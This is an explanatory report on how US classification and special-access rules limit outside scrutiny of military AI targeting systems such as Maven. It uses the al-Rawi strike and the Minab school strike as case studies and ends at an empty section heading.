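# Classification and secrecy as barriers to outside scrutiny of military AI

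## What is secret about military AI, and who may see it?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to find targets, combine intelligence from many sources and advise commanders. Most of this work takes place in classified programs, where secrecy rules determine who may learn how well a system performs and what it did when something went wrong. Outside scrutiny means examination by people who do not answer to the commanders, program offices or companies responsible for a system: legislators, inspectors, judges, reporters and academic researchers. The United States has the fullest public record on the subject. Its main secrecy rules date from 2009 and contain nothing specific to AI.

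### What military AI consists of

The simplest form of military AI is image recognition software, which marks vehicles, buildings or people in drone and satellite pictures. Decision-support systems rank, recommend or summarize for a human who formally makes the decision. Autonomous weapons, once switched on, select and attack targets without another human command. The newest systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Agencies now run them on classified networks, which are government networks approved for classified data and separated from the public internet. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump issued a directive in June 2026 to speed up the adoption of AI across the national security agencies and update the policies that govern it.

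The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system supplied by the software company Palantir, began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used computer vision to search drone footage from the Middle East for possible militant hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. An officer can ask for a list of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. The software also proposes which unit should strike, from what direction and with which munitions. After the strike, it can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. In late 2024 Maven gained Claude, a frontier model made by Anthropic. The government has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and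 domestic surveillance, and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. During the war with Iran, which came in between, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Pentagon's AI chief. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). So the existence, maker and general purpose of such a system need not be secret. Officials advertise all three, but not the details that would let someone judge the system.

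### How information becomes classified

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification, based on the harm an official could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure. Disclosing Confidential information would cause "damage" to national security, Secret information "serious damage", and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". The official must be able to identify or describe the harm. An official who significantly doubts the need to classify information must leave it unclassified, but this rule gives nobody a right to sue.

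Expected harm is not enough by itself. The government must own the information, control it, or have had it produced, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. AI is not among them. Four of the eight matter most here:

- military plans, weapons systems or operations
- intelligence activities, sources and methods
- scientific and technological matters relating to national security
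- the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems

The order also forbids officials to classify anything in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment.

Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with written delegation may make original classification decisions. The Defense Department has hundreds of people with this authority, according to a government notice cited in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The pilot uses an Air Force system of AI tools, which will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions if the trial succeeds.

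Nearly all classification marking is derivative. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarizes classified information must carry its markings over to the new document, and needs no original classification authority to do so. The same applies to anyone who follows a classification guide, in which an official with that authority has set the classification levels of facts about a program. If a guide puts a system's detection performance at Secret, anyone who repeats the figure in a test report, slide or email must mark that document Secret too. If the sources have different declassification dates, the new document takes the latest one.

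The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* gives the last available totals, for 2017: 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. The derivative total is a rough estimate based on sampling by agencies, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises the classification system, has called the data "problematic" in its own reporting. ISOO has published no government-wide count for any later year. The number of derivative decisions has probably risen, because software that summarizes classified intelligence for 100,000 users continually produces new classified text.

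Authors must mark each portion of a document as classified or unclassified. Where only a small part is classified, they should, if practicable, move it to an addendum so that the rest can circulate. A test report therefore need not be entirely secret. But officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals a connection that no single item does. For example, a hundred unclassified maintenance tickets about a target-recognition model could together show where it fails.

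### Clearance, need to know and special access

A security clearance does not by itself entitle someone to read a particular classified file. Under the Obama administration's order, an agency must have found the reader eligible for access, and the reader must have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. A reader has a need to know if the executive branch judges that they require that particular information for official work. This is often the harder condition for outside scrutiny to meet, because wanting to know whether a system works, even for good reason, is not official work.

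Some classified intelligence is also compartmented, which means that only people admitted by name to a particular compartment may see it. Agencies use compartments mainly to protect the sources and methods behind a report. AcqNotes, a reference site on defense purchasing, describes the control systems for compartmented intelligence as perhaps the best-known special access programs in intelligence.

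A special access program restricts access to classified information more tightly than the information's classification level requires. Only a few senior officials may create one, and unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the information faces an exceptional threat and that the normal rules cannot protect it. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) distinguishes acknowledged programs, whose existence is public but whose details are classified, from unacknowledged ones, whose existence is secret. The Federation of American Scientists cites Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as a past example of an unacknowledged program. A waived program is an unacknowledged program that the Secretary of Defense has excluded from the normal reports to Congress, as *Title 10* of the U.S. Code allows, and disclosed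 only to a few committee leaders.

To join a special access program, a person must be nominated by someone who already has access and who vouches for their need to know. An approving official then decides, and for the more tightly held programs that official can be the program's own manager. The newcomer signs a separate nondisclosure agreement and becomes subject to random polygraph examinations. An outsider who suspects a problem cannot apply for access, and would not know that an unacknowledged program exists.

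The level below all of these is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but which a law, regulation or policy requires or allows agencies to restrict. Readers don't need a clearance to see it, but agencies can still keep it from general circulation, and one proposal would exempt it from public-records requests. CUI can include routine paperwork. For example, the Defense Department now puts the label on new copies of the form that tells contractors on acknowledged special access programs which security rules apply to their work.

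### What an evaluator would need

Anyone judging a military AI system would want six kinds of record. Classification guides differ from program to program, and many are themselves restricted, so the restrictions given here are only those that the order's categories make likely.

- The purpose of the system and its rules of use: which decisions it may feed, and what a human must check first. General policy is often public. The rules for a particular operation count as military plans or operations, and so are usually classified. Contract terms, including the developer's usage policy as the parties negotiated it, are more likely to be CUI or a company's confidential business information.
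- Training and test data. Drone video and intercepted signals can show what American sensors are able to pick up, which brings in the category for intelligence sources and methods and often a compartment too. Such data also stays on secure machines: the Pentagon cannot train a model on a classified data set in commercial data centers, an official told the conference that Harper covered. For a frontier model the original training data belongs to the developer, who keeps it as a trade secret.
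- Test results. These describe the capabilities and vulnerabilities of a system almost by definition, so classification is the normal outcome for a deployed weapon or targeting tool. Results from an early prototype may be only CUI.
- Error rates in the field. The same category applies, and so does the one for operations, because the figure depends on what forces struck and what they later found there. The rule on compilations can reach a field error rate even where the single events are unclassified.
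- Logs of individual decisions, meaning what the software received, what it recommended and what the operator did next. The logs sit on a classified network, and each entry takes on the markings of the intelligence it draws on. One compartmented source can close an entry to a reviewer who is cleared for everything else in it.
- Incident reports. The location, the weapon and the intelligence behind a failed strike may all be properly classified. The bare fact that the software made a mistake is harder to bring under the order, given the ban on hiding error, but investigators seldom write the mistake down apart from the circumstances.

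Some of the six are easier to release than others. An agency could publish the rules of use or a rounded test score and reveal little about its sensors. Decision logs are nearly impossible to release in bulk, but an investigator would need them to establish whether the software's recommendation led to a particular death.

### Who may read one test result

In a hypothetical test, a model that looks for mobile missile launchers in drone video marks 8 of every 100 ordinary trucks as launchers. At that false-alarm rate, in a district with 1,000 ordinary trucks and 10 launchers, the model would raise about 80 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. Under the program's classification guide, detection performance is Secret because an enemy who knew which trucks fool the model could build decoys. A test engineer without original classification authority follows the guide and marks the report's paragraph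 on the false-alarm rate Secret, but leaves the test dates and the description of the method unclassified.

The program officer who ordered the test has the clearance and the need to know, and reads the whole report.

An inspector from the Defense Department inspector general's office can also read it if they have a Secret clearance and need it for an audit. If the model belongs to a special access program, the inspector must also get access to that program, because the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) applies to the inspector general's office like the rest of the department. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, may receive such access for specific projects.

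A member of one of the congressional defense committees may read the figure, even inside a special access program, if the program falls within the committee's jurisdiction. If it is a waived program, only the chair and the senior minority member, of the committee's members, may read the figure, unless the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary approves someone else.

The committee's aides have less access than its members. An aide with a clearance and a need to know can read an ordinary Secret figure. For special access programs, the Department of Defense's instruction lets one professional staff member from each party on a committee see everything in the committee's jurisdiction that is not waived. Aides in a member's personal office get no access to these programs, so a member who has read the figure may have no trusted expert to ask about it.

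The developer's access depends on the contract. Company staff with clearances may read the results their contract covers, and might well have run the test. Their uncleared colleagues may not read those results, even if they built the model. A company whose general-purpose model reached the program through another supplier may not read them either, unless its own staff have access under a contract. If the company measures false alarms on its own pictures, at its own expense and outside any government work, the result is not government information, and the order gives officials no power to classify it. However, that result would differ from the one in the government's test because the pictures would show different trucks.

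A university researcher cannot see the figure, even with a clearance from another project. The order lets agencies waive the need-to-know requirement for people doing historical research, former presidents and vice presidents, and certain former senior officials, but not for people studying a system now in service. To see the figure, the researcher would have to become a consultant to the program or to one of its official reviewers, and then could not publish it.

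The journalist may have the test dates and the description of the method if someone releases them. Leaking the false-alarm rate would not declassify it, and officials who saw it in a newspaper would still have to treat it as Secret. If an official cannot set an earlier date, classification normally lasts 10 years, though the official can set a term of up to 25. A false-alarm rate classified for 10 years when Project Maven began in 2017 would be declassified in 2027, but it would describe software that sorted drone footage, not the system that now draws up target lists.

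## How much of this secrecy is needed, and what does the excess cost?

### The case for secrecy

Suppose the model from the truck example finds 90 percent of missile launchers in the open, but only 30 percent of those under a certain kind of netting. If an enemy parks 10 launchers in the open, the model finds about 9. If the program publishes both figures and the enemy covers the launchers with that netting, the model finds about 3. The software hasn't changed, but publication has reduced the number of launchers it finds by two-thirds. Without the figures, the enemy would have to learn about the netting by trial, losing launchers and never knowing for certain which precaution had worked.

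Knowing what triggers false alarms also helps an enemy build decoys, and each decoy may draw a missile or take up an analyst's time. Engineers can sometimes remove such a weakness by retraining the model, but a sensor's limits can stay worth hiding for years because the camera on a satellite in orbit cannot be replaced.

Training data can reveal how the government got it. An enemy who sees a set of labeled radio intercepts will stop using the links they came from. Photographs taken inside a weapons plant show that someone had access to it. Because outsiders can sometimes extract pieces of training data from a finished model, the model may need the same protection as the data. Nobody can take back such a disclosure. A former official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that careless declassification could ruin cyber exploits, damage foreign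 relationships and get people killed.

According to the mosaic argument, agencies must also withhold individually harmless information, because the pieces together reveal a secret. AI strengthens this argument. A foreign analyst once needed months to read every contract notice, job advertisement and conference talk that mentioned an American system. A language model can now read them all in a day and match the radar named in one to the base named in another. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that an adversary can infer sensitive facts by combining declassified scraps, and that faster declassification may speed this up.

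But the mosaic argument has no natural limit, because any fact might be the missing piece, and an outsider who doubts it cannot check without seeing the other pieces. The Obama administration's rule on compilations is stricter. It allows a collection to be classified only if it reveals a new connection. AI could help test that condition. Before releasing a document, an agency could give a model everything already public and see whether adding the document lets the model work out a secret. If the model can work out the secret without the document, withholding it protects very little.

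### Estimates of overclassification

Officials have complained for decades that the government classifies too much. Lawfare quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, saying so in 2005, and the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists overclassification among the system's longstanding problems. Figures for the extent of overclassification range from 8 to 90 percent because they measure different things.

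The high figure comes from a widely repeated estimate of 50 to 90 percent. *Secrecy's End* (Hathaway, 2021) cites a 2016 hearing at which Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the House oversight committee, said that other people's estimates of the share of classified material "not properly labeled" fell in that range. The phrase covers a Secret document marked Top Secret as well as one that should not have been classified at all.

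Another approach is to count how often reviewers overturn classifications. *Testimony of Scott Amey about Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy* suggests that a 50 percent rate of overturned classifications might be a rough guide to the whole system. In fiscal 2024 the rate was higher at the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which hears appeals when agencies refuse to declassify documents. ISOO reports that the panel released 20 of 33 documents in full and 6 in part. However, people appeal over documents they expect to be harmless, and many of these were old. One set concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. An agency may have been right to classify such documents originally, even if it should no longer withhold them.

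The low figure comes from challenges by government employees to the markings on documents they hold. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported hundreds of these challenges in a year, of which 8 percent succeeded. The employees know the subject and, unlike most appellants, can read the document. But the agency that classified the document rules first on a challenge, and most of the challenges came from just a few agencies.

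ISOO's inspectors also read 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal 2024 and found errors in 34 percent. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure reflects careless paperwork more than needless secrecy. Their review of nine classification guides is more worrying, because a single guide can determine the markings on thousands of documents. Eight of the nine were deficient, and three gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the reader. The guides came from the Commerce and State departments and from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which funds a good deal of military AI.

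None of these figures comes from a random sample or is specific to AI. They are good evidence that overclassification is common, but they cannot show whether it affects a tenth of AI test reports or most of them.

The financial cost is just as uncertain. Amey put the government's spending on classification at $16.2 billion in fiscal 2015, with another $1.3 billion spent by contractors and other outside bodies. Much of that would remain if agencies classified less, because they would still need vaults, guards and secure networks. Agencies later told ISOO that they spent $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether the drop between 2021 and 2023 was real or came from changes in accounting.

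### Why officials mark too much

Goitein (2023), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told a Senate committee that every incentive pushes officials toward secrecy, because they face harsh penalties for failing to protect information that later turns out to be sensitive, while nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying something wrongly. A test engineer who is unsure about a paragraph therefore risks no serious penalty by marking it Secret, and the people harmed by that choice may never learn that the paragraph exists.

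On paper, officials can be punished for classifying too much as well as too little. *EO 13526*, the Obama administration's order, allows sanctions against people who fail to classify information properly, and requires officials with original classification authority to take yearly training that covers overclassification. President Reagan's 1982 executive order had already banned classifying information to hide error or embarrassment. If Goitein is right, nobody has faced serious consequences for breaking that ban.

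This ban is hard to enforce because it depends on the official's purpose. A failed weapons test is embarrassing but also reveals a vulnerability, so whoever classifies it can truthfully cite the vulnerability. An engineer who copied the marking from a guide may have had no purpose at all. Some officials may not know the full rule, since ISOO found that one agency's training for derivative classifiers omitted some of the material on what they are forbidden to classify.

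In 2011, Goitein and Shapiro proposed in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* that officials write a short explanation of each classification decision. The Federation of American Scientists thought it far from obvious that this would work. An official who sincerely believes a document is sensitive can easily write a sentence saying why. The Knight First Amendment Institute has proposed financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and cash awards for employees who successfully challenge a classification marking.

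### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes secrecy more harmful. She starts from the premise that checks on the executive are already weak. Voters cannot see classified decisions, so they rely on congressional committees, courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers to look on their behalf. In a Just Security essay of the same name, Deeks writes that the committees are short of staff and expertise and that courts largely defer to the executive.

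Secrecy also shrinks the group of people who make a policy, so fewer people can improve it beforehand and mistakes are easier to hide afterwards. *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book published by the Miller Center, gives the example of the Gulf of Tonkin incident in 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. Deeks argues that Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such broad authority to use force in Vietnam if more officials and members of Congress had known the truth.

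The second black box is the model. Its users, and often its programmers, cannot tell why it made a particular recommendation. An overseer who gets past the secrecy may therefore still find no explanation, and the official who acted on the recommendation may not have one either. Deeks argues that four public-law values suffer as a result:

- Legality. Government lawyers will struggle to trace what data a contractor used to train a model, or whether an agency collected that data lawfully. Even without AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood the National Security Agency's surveillance tools and misinformed the court that supervises them. Lawyers also lose influence to the engineers who decide what a model should prioritize.
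- Competence. Senior officials may feel pressure to approve tools that they cannot judge. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, interviewed many officials who admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts.
- Accountability. After a drone strike, outsiders often cannot tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If software contributed, the fault may also lie with whoever supplied the data, built the model or approved its use.
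- Justification. The executive can already refuse to explain a decision because the reasons are classified. With an opaque model, it may have no reasons to give.

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Faiza Patel (2025), also of the Brennan Center, accepts this diagnosis but is more doubtful about the remedies, which include reports to Congress like those on covert action. Such reports are designed for separate, identifiable actions, but a battlefield command system may run around the clock. Deeks also hopes that technology companies will act as a check. Patel thinks this unlikely of companies that urge the government to adopt AI and warn that regulation would hamper innovation. Events since then partly support both views. Anthropic refused some military work, but the government turned to other companies.

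Testers can learn how often a model is wrong without understanding its inner workings, by running it on thousands of pictures for which they know the right answer. Human analysts cannot fully explain their judgments either, and unlike a model, they cannot look at the same picture a hundred times as if it were new. So opacity alone does not prevent oversight. But if counting mistakes is the main way to judge a model, keeping the counts secret does more harm than it would for a system that engineers could check by reading its design. Tests also reveal little about conditions that the testers did not think of, and there an explanation would help.

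### How secrecy makes systems less reliable

Deeks writes that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink. In an AI program, it first reduces the number of people looking for errors. If each reviewer independently has a 10 percent chance of noticing a given flaw, five reviewers have a 41 percent chance of finding it, and fifty have a 99.5 percent chance. The real gap may be wider, because colleagues in one program share assumptions and deadlines and tend to miss the same things. But fifty outsiders without the real imagery might find fewer flaws than five insiders who have it.

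The flaw may then go unnoticed in testing. If the test pictures come from the same flights as the training pictures, a model can score well by recognizing the terrain around the launchers. Another laboratory could expose this by repeating the test with its own pictures, but it cannot obtain a classified model and may not know there is a result to check.

Even if the program finds the flaw, staff on another program that uses the same underlying model may not learn of it, because the finding is Secret and they may have no recognized need to know. The 9/11 Commission found that overclassification blocked the sharing of intelligence in a similar way.

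Secrecy hurts buyers too. If three suppliers each offer a score from a different secret test, a purchasing office cannot tell which model is best. The Pentagon has also restricted weapons-test results that used to be public. Weak suppliers benefit from this secrecy. Deeks cites reports that some contractors, including ones that worked on Project Maven, persuaded the Pentagon to buy unremarkable technology by describing it in military language.

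Much of this harm comes from barriers between people who all hold clearances. Agencies could reduce it without telling the public anything, for example by testing every supplier's model on the same classified set of images. No one outside the government knows how much harm there is, because measuring it would require the failure rates of secret systems.

### Facts that help an enemy and facts that help an evaluator

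In 2018 the Defense Department stopped publishing the number of American troops in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, even for past months. When a member of Congress objected, Defense Secretary James Mattis agreed that Americans "should know everything that doesn't give the enemy an advantage," as the Federation of American Scientists reported. If agencies applied this test to AI systems, they would release more than they do now.

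Knowing which type of netting hides a launcher from the model mainly helps an enemy. An outside evaluator needs to know that the program looks for such weaknesses and fixes them, but not the details. Knowing whether anyone retested the model after its last software update mainly helps an evaluator. Skipping that test is a serious failing, but disclosing it gives an enemy no hint about where to hide.

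An evaluator needs the false-alarm rate at night to judge whether operators should trust the software then, but an enemy could use the same figure to decide when to put out decoys. An agency could publish a range, or delay publication until it has replaced the model, while showing the exact figure only to cleared reviewers. The order does not encourage such compromises, because it requires officials who are first classifying a fact to consider what harm disclosure could do, but not how much overseers would learn.

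Patel points to a precedent for partial release. Congress required the executive to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for declassification, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programs worked and whether agencies obeyed the rules. Patel concludes that the government could release more about national security AI than people commonly assume. That seems right for rules of use and compliance records, but it is less clear for performance data, because an agency may have to redact the figure that an evaluator most wants.

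### The Pentagon's AI classification pilot

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), to begin within six months. According to Lawrence, Feinberg wrote in his memo that existing procedures lead to incorrect classifications, which trap data in "stovepipes," and delay the release of information, which erodes public trust. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported the rollout on November 24.

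The Air Force had described a narrower purpose in August. In a request to industry quoted in IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, it said that manual classification keeps the military from sharing data fast enough for joint command and control. ACME could therefore achieve this purpose by getting test results to more officers sooner, without releasing anything to the public.

Software should be good at preventing the clerical errors that ISOO's inspectors found most often. It could also count classification decisions, which nobody has done reliably across the government, and help with the department's backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The State Department has used AI in declassification since 2022, and by June 2024 had used it to review 450,000 diplomatic cables. The Public Interest Declassification Board advises the President and Congress, and its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar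 Year 2025* (2026) describes a CIA demonstration of similar tools. The board discussed a briefing on ACME in November, according to its meeting notice.

Choosing the right classification level is harder. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, Gelbard and Hamilton tested several models on declassified government documents at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 2025. DeBERTa, a small language model first released in 2020, recognized just over 70 percent of the Top Secret documents. Current frontier models would probably do better, but Gelbard and Hamilton warn that the human markings in their data are uncertain. A better model would not fix that, because a model trained on overclassified documents will learn to overclassify.

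Wallin expects automation to reduce some mislabeling, but told Lawrence that it could also spread mistakes faster and send sensitive information to allies with weak computer security. If ACME becomes the department's single reference, one wrong entry could affect every document that relies on that entry. The pilot also does not change the incentive to overclassify. Officers will still take a personal risk if they overrule the software to mark a document lower, but not if they accept a marking that is too high.

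## When a military AI system fails, what is recorded and what is released?

After a strike kills the wrong people, outsiders often cannot tell whether software helped choose the target. There may be no record of whether it did, or investigators may know but the military has withheld their findings or published an account that omits the software. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish these cases, which call for different remedies. A right to see records is useless if none exist, and better record-keeping does little for outside scrutiny if officials never release anything. The relevant records are incident data, meaning what an AI system took in, put out and contributed to when something went wrong.

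### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of February 2, 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at an American base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few meters away. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that machine learning from Project Maven had helped identify the targets.

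The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake. In January 2025 it sent his family a condolence letter that did not describe the circumstances of the strike, and that summer it acknowledged one civilian casualty in a published review. The casualty-monitoring group Airwars identified the victim and, with The Independent, asked whether AI had caused the error. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a CENTCOM spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI anywhere in the targeting process, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

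The second answer makes the first nearly worthless, because an investigation that could not detect the use of AI would have found no indication of it whether or not the military had used it. It is less clear why the military could not know. The logs may never have existed, someone may have deleted them, or they may have been on a server that the spokesperson's office did not check. It seems clear, though, that nobody had attached the information to the record of the strike.

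A civilian-harm assessment would not have supplied that information. Officials carry out these assessments to check reports of civilian deaths. They determine whether American forces struck that place at that time and whether the people who died were civilians, and they can do both without knowing who or what first picked the target. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of these assessments and says they have not so far examined the technology behind target selection.

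The software's role can also drop out of the record before the strike. Suppose a model flags a truck in drone footage. An analyst watches the video, agrees, and enters the truck's coordinates in a target list, and a commander approves the attack. If the list entry reads only "vehicle, confirmed on video," the commander and any later investigator will see a human judgment, although nobody would have looked at that truck without the model.

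The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which adopted Project Maven, has since taken a step toward fixing this. In 2025 its director said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice for intelligence products generated with AI. The notice will help investigators only if it stays attached when someone copies a location from the product into a target list.

Even a clear record that AI flagged the car would not prove that AI caused al-Rawi's death. The software could have identified the car correctly while a person misjudged who was standing near it. The software could also have misidentified the car, since Airwars writes that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq. Without the record, nobody can tell which error occurred, so the military can't learn which one to fix.

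### The Minab school strike

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate guided munitions that had not malfunctioned. If so, the missiles hit what they were aimed at, and the error lay in the choice of target.

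Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 175. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's total of 156, which includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Airwars spent months matching names to public sources and identified 157 people, 123 of them children. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives the group's range as 157 to 168. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157, while a separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 had died. Iranian officials gave the figure of more than 175. The prosecutor and Airwars both broke the dead down by role and their totals differ by only one, so the true number is probably close to theirs.

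The first facts came out quickly. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been struck. On March 5, Reuters reported that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. According to Crust News, within two weeks of the strike the New York Times had the preliminary finding that CENTCOM got the coordinates from a database kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency, in which the school still counted as belonging to the base.

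On March 13, more than a hundred House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether the AI system Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy (Office of Congressman Jason Crow, *Crow, 120 Members Demand Answers on School Strike in Iran*, 2026). The group's leaders called the department's reply "completely unacceptable" and said that Hegseth was refusing to answer (Office of Congressman Jason Crow, *Crow, Jacobs, Ansari Blast Unacceptable Response from DoD on Civilian Harm*, 2026).

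A general from outside CENTCOM led the formal inquiry, and its findings reached CENTCOM in April. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. He also promised to publish the findings once it was finished. In June the Associated Press (2026) reported that senators had added a provision to the annual defense bill that would limit Hegseth's office to a quarter of its travel funds until Congress received the unredacted investigation. On June 24, President Trump was still saying, "I don't think it was us."

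On July 13, twenty-five senators asked for the complete investigation and an unclassified version suitable for public release, both by July 20. They wrote that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Investigation of Deadly Iran School Strike*). In the response quoted in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), the Pentagon said that the investigation was ongoing and did not say that the findings were too sensitive to release.

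Three days later CNN reported that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the standard assessment of the Minab strike. Analysts had finished the first two stages within a week, establishing what the missiles had hit and how badly. In the third, analysts who usually come from the Defense Intelligence Agency go through all the available intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider operation. Commanders almost always order this stage straight after a noteworthy strike.

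The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* recounts two explanations for the delay from CNN's sources, which could both be true. One was that the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. The other was that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a similar review contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program and the agency's director then lost the job. The sources also said that CENTCOM had restricted access to the inquiry's interviews to a few officers. This kept the evidence from commanders who had clearances, were still launching strikes on Iran, and could have learned from the mistake.

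Bloomberg described the unreleased findings in September. On October 13 Congressman Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections on November 3. The Pentagon had still not released them as of November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

Some of the findings may be properly classified, such as how American forces watch the missile base. But an unclassified version could include the age of the database entry and whether anyone had checked it, without describing any sensors. Newspapers have already reported much of this, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, the plan to wait for an election has nothing to do with protecting secrets.

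### Outdated intelligence and the alleged reliance on AI

The evidence that outdated intelligence led to the strike is strong. Satellite images show the wall, archived copies of the school's website show a school next to the compound, and officials have described the old database entry to several news organizations. According to press reports, which the senators' letter summarizes, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Others later reviewed the site several times, but nobody updated the database. Before the strike, commanders ignored warnings in the system that the intelligence on targets was old, for "expediency." These details come from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon has not confirmed them. Airwars (2026) notes that by June the United States had said only that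 the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

The evidence about AI is thinner because it comes mainly from Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the internal review. As EconoTimes retells their account, military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended attacking it on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists AI-assisted targeting as a contributing factor, but reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

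Palantir and Bloomberg's sources could both be right. If Maven received a record labeled "Revolutionary Guard facility" and ranked it as one, the software worked as designed, and the fault lay in the record and in the people who relied on the ranking. Whether that counts as an AI failure depends on what Maven should have done. One might reasonably expect a system that combines many sources to find the analyst's note from 2019, or at least to rank an old entry lower. No public evidence shows whether Maven had access to the note, or whether the warnings about old intelligence appeared on the screens of those who approved the target.

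Others have played down the software's role. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* reported that Scott Bade, a technology analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought people had been too quick to blame AI for a human error. Bade said so in the first weeks of the war, well before Bloomberg's report. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CENTCOM commander, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that a person had made the final call. He may well be right, but his account does not show how much that person relied on the software. Anthropic did not know what role, if any, had been played by its model Claude, which was then part of Maven.

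American forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because their maps and databases showed it in the wrong place. So an outdated database could have been enough to cause the Minab strike. AI would have made a difference if planners working by hand would have left the school off the target list, or taken long enough for someone to notice the mistake. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up that error. He was more worried about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a human or a machine decides.

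### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

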